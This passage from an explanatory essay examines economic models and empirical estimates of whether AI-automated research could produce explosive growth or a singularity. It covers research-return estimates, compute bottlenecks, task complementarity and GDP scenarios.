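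f_Y + f_S · r_S + f_H · r_H + f_A · r_A / (labour share) > 1

where the labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers.

The condition comes from tracing the effects of a 1 percent increase in the number of AI workers. The larger AI workforce produces f_Y percent more goods, which pay for more computers. It also makes software f_S · r_S percent more efficient and chips f_H · r_H percent better, so each dollar spent on computing supports more AI workers. It raises general technology by f_A · r_A percent, and investment turns that into a larger gain in output, so the condition divides this term by the labour share. If these effects add up to more than 1 percent, the resulting increase in AI workers is larger than the initial one. Without software and chips, the condition reduces to the one from Aghion, Jones and Jones.

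The earlier measurements give an r of about 5 for chips and 0.32 for general research. For software, take an r of 1, and take a labour share of 0.6. If AI automates the same share f of tasks in all four sectors, the left side is

f · (1 + 1 + 5 + 0.32/0.6) = 7.53 · f

so growth becomes explosive when f is above about 13 percent. Automating chip research alone would require a share of 20 percent, because 0.2 × 5 = 1. Automating all of software research and nothing else also gives exactly 1, which makes it a borderline case.

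Chips account for about two thirds of that total of 7.53, so the result depends heavily on the estimate of 5 for chips. With the lower estimate of 2.5, which is based on the chip industry's productivity, the thresholds would be about 20 percent across all sectors, or 40 percent for chip research alone. Even these may be too low because, as Trammell and Korinek note, the estimate of 5 assumes that chip research gained nothing from progress in other industries.

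Davidson and colleagues also simulated how long an explosion would take. The middle column below applies the values above to their condition.

| Tasks automated | Left side of the condition | Time to singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 15% in every sector | 1.1 | about 16 years |
| 20% in every sector | 1.5 | about 9 years |
| All software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.3 | about 6 years |

The software scenario reaches the singularity first, even though its total is lower than in the 20 percent scenario, because software improves much faster than the economy as a whole. The condition determines whether growth explodes, but the date also depends on how fast each technology is improving at the start.

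These dates are not forecasts, because the simulations keep the returns to research constant however far technology advances and rely on investment rates that Davidson and colleagues themselves call unrealistic. Building chip factories and power stations also takes years, which matters a lot in a process that is supposed to take six years.

### Feedback that comes in steps

All of these equations treat feedback as continuous, so that a slightly better AI immediately does slightly better research. Ord objects that real feedback comes in steps, because developers have to design, train and deploy a new model before it can help with the next one. He calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

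Each step adds a finite amount, so reaching infinity by some date would take infinitely many steps before that date. This is possible only if the time per step shrinks towards zero fast enough for the total time to be finite. Steps of 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to two years. Steps of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so there is no singularity however much each step adds. If the steps do shrink fast enough, the gain per step can stay constant or even fall, as long as the total gain still grows without limit.

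If each generation takes a fixed time, even the equation dA/dt = A² no longer makes A infinite in finite time. Starting from A = 1 and adding A² at each step gives 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and so on, which is only double-exponential growth.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985 in which the steps do shrink. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. The researchers then run twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on, so the singularity arrives after four years. But suppose no doubling can take less than a month, perhaps because factories need that long to make new chips. After four years, computers would be only 64 times faster than at the start. From then on their speed would double every month, or about 4,000-fold a year.

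Ord thinks such a minimum is likely. Some loops take seconds, such as an AI rewriting the software tools around a model, but they probably run out of improvements quickly if the model itself doesn't change. Designing a better way to train models takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. He therefore expects growth to accelerate while AI shortens the loops, continue at a fast exponential rate once they can't get any shorter, and then level off as the technology approaches its limits.

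The objection affects the later part of the curve more than the beginning. In the software example with β = 0.8, efficiency doubles every two and a half months by the end of the third year and every four weeks by the end of the fourth. If each round requires several months of training, the continuous equation is probably a poor approximation by then. A single round could achieve several doublings, but only a finite number.

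Rising growth rates therefore also do not show that a singularity is coming. If an AI system improved by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, and the pattern continued, its abilities would grow faster than any exponential but remain finite at every date. Ord doesn't find this reassuring. If AI only made research ten times faster and the speed-up never increased, each year would still bring a decade's worth of progress.

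## Estimates for AI research, and the bottlenecks

When AI does all the research and compute is fixed, software progress keeps accelerating only if r is above 1. Economists estimate r for AI software much as they do for chips or corn, by dividing the growth rate of the software's algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate that language models' efficiency grows at a continuously compounded rate of about 1.1, or about threefold a year. OpenAI's staff grew at a rate of 0.85, or about 2.3-fold a year, after it released ChatGPT in late 2022. Dividing 1.1 by 0.85 gives an r of 1.3.

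Estimates from other data fall on both sides of 1. The lowest one below comes from Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, who studied chess engines in 2024. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) has the newest estimate, which is for inference efficiency, the amount of work a trained model does per unit of compute. Inference efficiency determines how many AI researchers a fixed stock of computers can run.

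| Software | r | 90 or 95% range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engines | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Inference efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |

A separate estimate for computer vision, by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, is 1.2.

All of these estimates are weak, partly because nobody has good records of research effort. The figure of 1.89 measures effort by the number of published papers on natural language processing. That leaves out ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections in language models, which came from computer vision. Tadepalli instead uses staff numbers at leading AI companies, which more than doubled each year. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by only about 23 percent a year, and dividing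 by that rate would put r above 4.

OpenAI's spending on experimental compute grew at a rate of 1.3, faster than its workforce. Ho and Whitfill guess that compute makes up about two thirds of research spending. Weighting the two growth rates by these shares gives a growth rate of 1.15 for total research effort, which lowers the estimate of r from 1.3 to 0.96.

Efficiency is no easier to measure. Tadepalli combined four estimates of its growth, which range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year. The lowest alone would put r at 0.1, and the highest alone would put it at 1.4. The lowest comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older models with and without particular improvements. They could explain an almost 7,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, but nearly all of it came from changes that help more in larger training runs. Improvements that worked equally well at any scale raised efficiency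 only 2.6-fold over those 11 years.

If better algorithms help only when training runs also get bigger, progress would stall once compute stopped growing. But Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the evidence for this may reflect developers' incentives. Developers expected compute to keep growing, so they had little reason to look for algorithms that get more out of small training runs. Automated researchers with a fixed amount of compute would have a strong reason to look for them.

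### Tasks that still need people

The condition that r exceeds 1 also assumes that AI does all the research. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) argues that until it does, three things determine how much AI speeds up a field: the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

Suppose a research project consists of sequential steps, and AI makes half of them instantaneous. The project then takes half as long. If the people who used to do those steps join their colleagues on the remaining ones and halve the time those take, the project takes a quarter of its original time, so research output quadruples. Faster machines can't raise output further, because people still need time for the remaining steps.

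This is a case of complementary tasks with an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 0.5. In general, if machines can do a share f of the tasks, research output cannot exceed the human-only level multiplied by

(1 − f)^(−1/(1−σ))

| Share automated (f) | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 370 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 130,000 |

When σ is 0, tasks can't substitute for one another, so the slowest task determines the overall pace. Nobody has measured σ for AI research, so Tadepalli uses 0.61, a value from an economic model by Epoch AI.

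If f stays fixed, so does the ceiling, and progress eventually slows. But f can keep rising, and the last few percent raise the ceiling most. At a σ of 0.5, going from 90 to 99 percent automation raises it another hundredfold. Davidson and colleagues likewise found that complementary tasks do not prevent explosive growth if machines take over the remaining tasks fast enough.

Getting near the ceiling also takes a lot of machine labour. If a company's computers can run only as many AI researchers as it has human ones, research output can at most double, even if AI can do 90 percent of the tasks and the ceiling is 100.

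Tadepalli therefore derives two conditions for a software intelligence explosion. Each doubling of cumulative research effort must more than double both the ceiling and AI's efficiency at the tasks it can do. Rapid progress on one can't make up for slow progress on the other. If automation does not spread, the tasks people still do limit the pace of research, even as AI becomes more efficient. Spreading automation without improving efficiency leaves the same computers to cover more and more tasks.

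Tadepalli's estimate for efficiency is the 1.07 in the table of estimates, which barely meets the condition. To estimate how fast the ceiling rises, he uses data from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. This horizon doubled about every 131 days from 2023. Tadepalli attributes a little under half of that growth to better software and the rest to more compute. He also estimates, from the lengths of METR's test tasks, that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the remaining human work. Together these figures imply that doubling research effort doubles the ceiling 3.45 times, an 11-fold increase.

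The 60 percent depends on 15 tasks, the ones that took people more than four hours. Fitting the same curve to all tasks longer than one hour lowers that figure to about 30 percent and the 3.45 to about 1.4, which still meets the condition. METR's tasks also have a clear scope and automatic scoring, unlike much real research.

To see how much such choices matter, Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. The more robust result is that efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80 percent of draws. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Better data on how quickly AI gets cheaper to run would therefore narrow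 the uncertainty more than better data on any other input in his model.

### Whether researchers can replace experiments

Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments. That compute would stay fixed while the number of AI researchers grew. Ho and Whitfill consider a case where labour and compute substitute moderately well, with a σ of 1, and compute accounts for two thirds of research effort. Doubling the number of researchers then multiplies research effort by only 2^(1/3), a 26 percent increase. In this case, an explosion would require r above 3, which is higher than any of the central estimates.

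If labour and compute substitute for each other more easily than that, an r above 1 is again enough for an explosion. If they substitute less easily, a fixed supply of experiments rules one out unless ideas get easier to find as technology advances.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers in that period, and the more a company shifts towards the cheaper input, the more substitutable the two must be. This method gave a σ of 2.58, meaning that, by this measure, compute and researchers are good substitutes.

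But the companies were also building ever larger models, and testing an idea for a large model may take a large experiment. The price of a unit of compute fell, while the price of an experiment near the size of the best models rose faster than wages. When Whitfill and Wu used the number of such experiments as the input, they estimated σ at −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

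The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for 2024, in which experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute and final training runs took 10 percent. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't affect the estimates of σ if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong.

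Better software might also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If doubling efficiency doubled the number of useful experiments as well as the number of AI researchers, an r above 1 would be enough for explosive growth, whatever σ is. This holds only if small experiments remain informative. If researchers have to test ideas on models as large as the best ones, fixed compute allows only as many tests as before.

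Software progress could speed up a great deal even with a bottleneck. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a case where σ is about 0.83. In that case, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would not cause a singularity, but it would make software progress about 30 times faster, so a year's progress would take about 12 days.

### How strong the loop is now

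Cunningham and colleagues examined whether AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration. They measured capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. By their figures, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. They set r to 1 because efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year. For acceleration to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must at least double research effort, so each point must raise it by at least about 15 percent.

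Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold.

The true figure could well be lower. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overestimated the gain, and technical workers in a 2026 METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would be only 4.4 percent per point. Research effort also rises less than engineers' productivity, because it depends on compute too.

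But 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues believe that each point is becoming more valuable. Suppose the first eight points raised productivity by 4 percent each and the last eight by 14 percent each. The total gain would still be about fourfold, but the latest models would be close to the threshold.

The threshold is just as uncertain. The tripling of efficiency refers to the initial training of language models. For the whole process of building a model, Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold gains a year. In their formula, the tenfold estimate gives an r of 2.1 and a threshold of about 7 percent, which the rough estimate of 9 percent already exceeds. The calculation is therefore too imprecise to rule out that the loop is already self-sustaining.

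Evidence from inside AI companies shows that they are using AI much more, but it doesn't show how much this adds to their research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, as Cunningham and colleagues note. That compute is itself a research input, so if inputs grow faster and efficiency doesn't grow faster too, the measured r falls.

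In a METR experiment published the same month, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but largely stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. People working on the same problem kept making progress for longer, spending roughly $2,500 for each 1 percent of extra speed.

### From AI progress to GDP

Even a self-sustaining acceleration in AI research might not speed up the economy much. Cunningham and colleagues consider it plausible that AI will improve quickly at work that is easy to check, such as optimising code, and more slowly at the broader skills most jobs need. Progress on easily checked work could be enough to accelerate AI research.

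Complementary tasks also limit GDP. If σ is 0.5, the formula for research output implies that automating half of all the work in an economy would at most quadruple output, even if the machines cost nothing to run. Quadrupling over 15 years is growth of 9.7 percent a year.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the slow tasks "weak links". They estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, there would have been essentially no productivity growth from then to 2023. The machines already in use would have kept improving, but the tasks left to people would have held output back.

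Their simulations include a feedback loop in which machines help produce ideas. Growth eventually reaches at least 5 percent a year, and in one version income becomes infinite within a finite time. Yet output is only 4 percent higher by 2040 than it would have been with steady growth, and only 19 percent higher by 2060. For the first 75 years, it makes little difference whether machines eventually take over every task or people keep a few forever.

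These simulations are based on the history of automation, so they are a poor guide if AI spreads through the economy much faster than earlier machines did. Jones and Tonetti also used ChatGPT to estimate what share of tasks each industry had automated, and they describe this as the weak point in their results.

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep rising explosively but consider economic growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. Over 15 years, income doubles at 4.7 percent annual growth and rises tenfold at 16.6 percent.

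They accept that standard growth theory allows an explosion, but doubt whether everything it requires will happen at once. Automation would have to spread quickly across the whole economy and speed up research. Firms would have to invest, customers would have to buy the extra output, and cyberattacks would have to cause no serious damage. People would also have to keep spending heavily on whatever machines produce. If they spend their gains on services where they value human contact, or on goods that need scarce materials, those slower-growing sectors increasingly determine overall growth.

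Some people in the AI industry expect much faster growth. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested 10 to 15 percent a year. Moll and Imas suspect that AI insiders extrapolate from their own surroundings to the whole economy. They have bet that growth in American GDP per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033, though they could win the bet and still be wrong to doubt double-digit growth.

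Anthropic's own economists, Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues (2026), model three scenarios for the American economy in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, published through the company's Anthropic Institute. In the modest scenario, GDP in 2030 is 1.6 percent higher than it would be without AI. In the substantial scenario, it is 8.3 percent higher. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, GDP is 32 percent higher, and growth reaches 15 percent a year. The economists assign no probabilities to the scenarios.

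The outcome depends on how widely people use AI as well as on what it can do. Anton Korinek, who leads Anthropic's studies of transformative AI, said in Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) that even AI with amazing abilities has no economic effect if nobody uses it.

Very little of the 15 percent comes from the feedback loop between technology and research, and almost all the extra growth comes from machines rapidly taking over existing work. Automated research raises labour productivity by well under 1 percent in all three scenarios, because research still needs physical work and new ideas take years to add up. The model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation, so it cannot produce a singularity under any assumptions, and Korinek and colleagues regard its estimate of the research effect as a likely lower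 bound.
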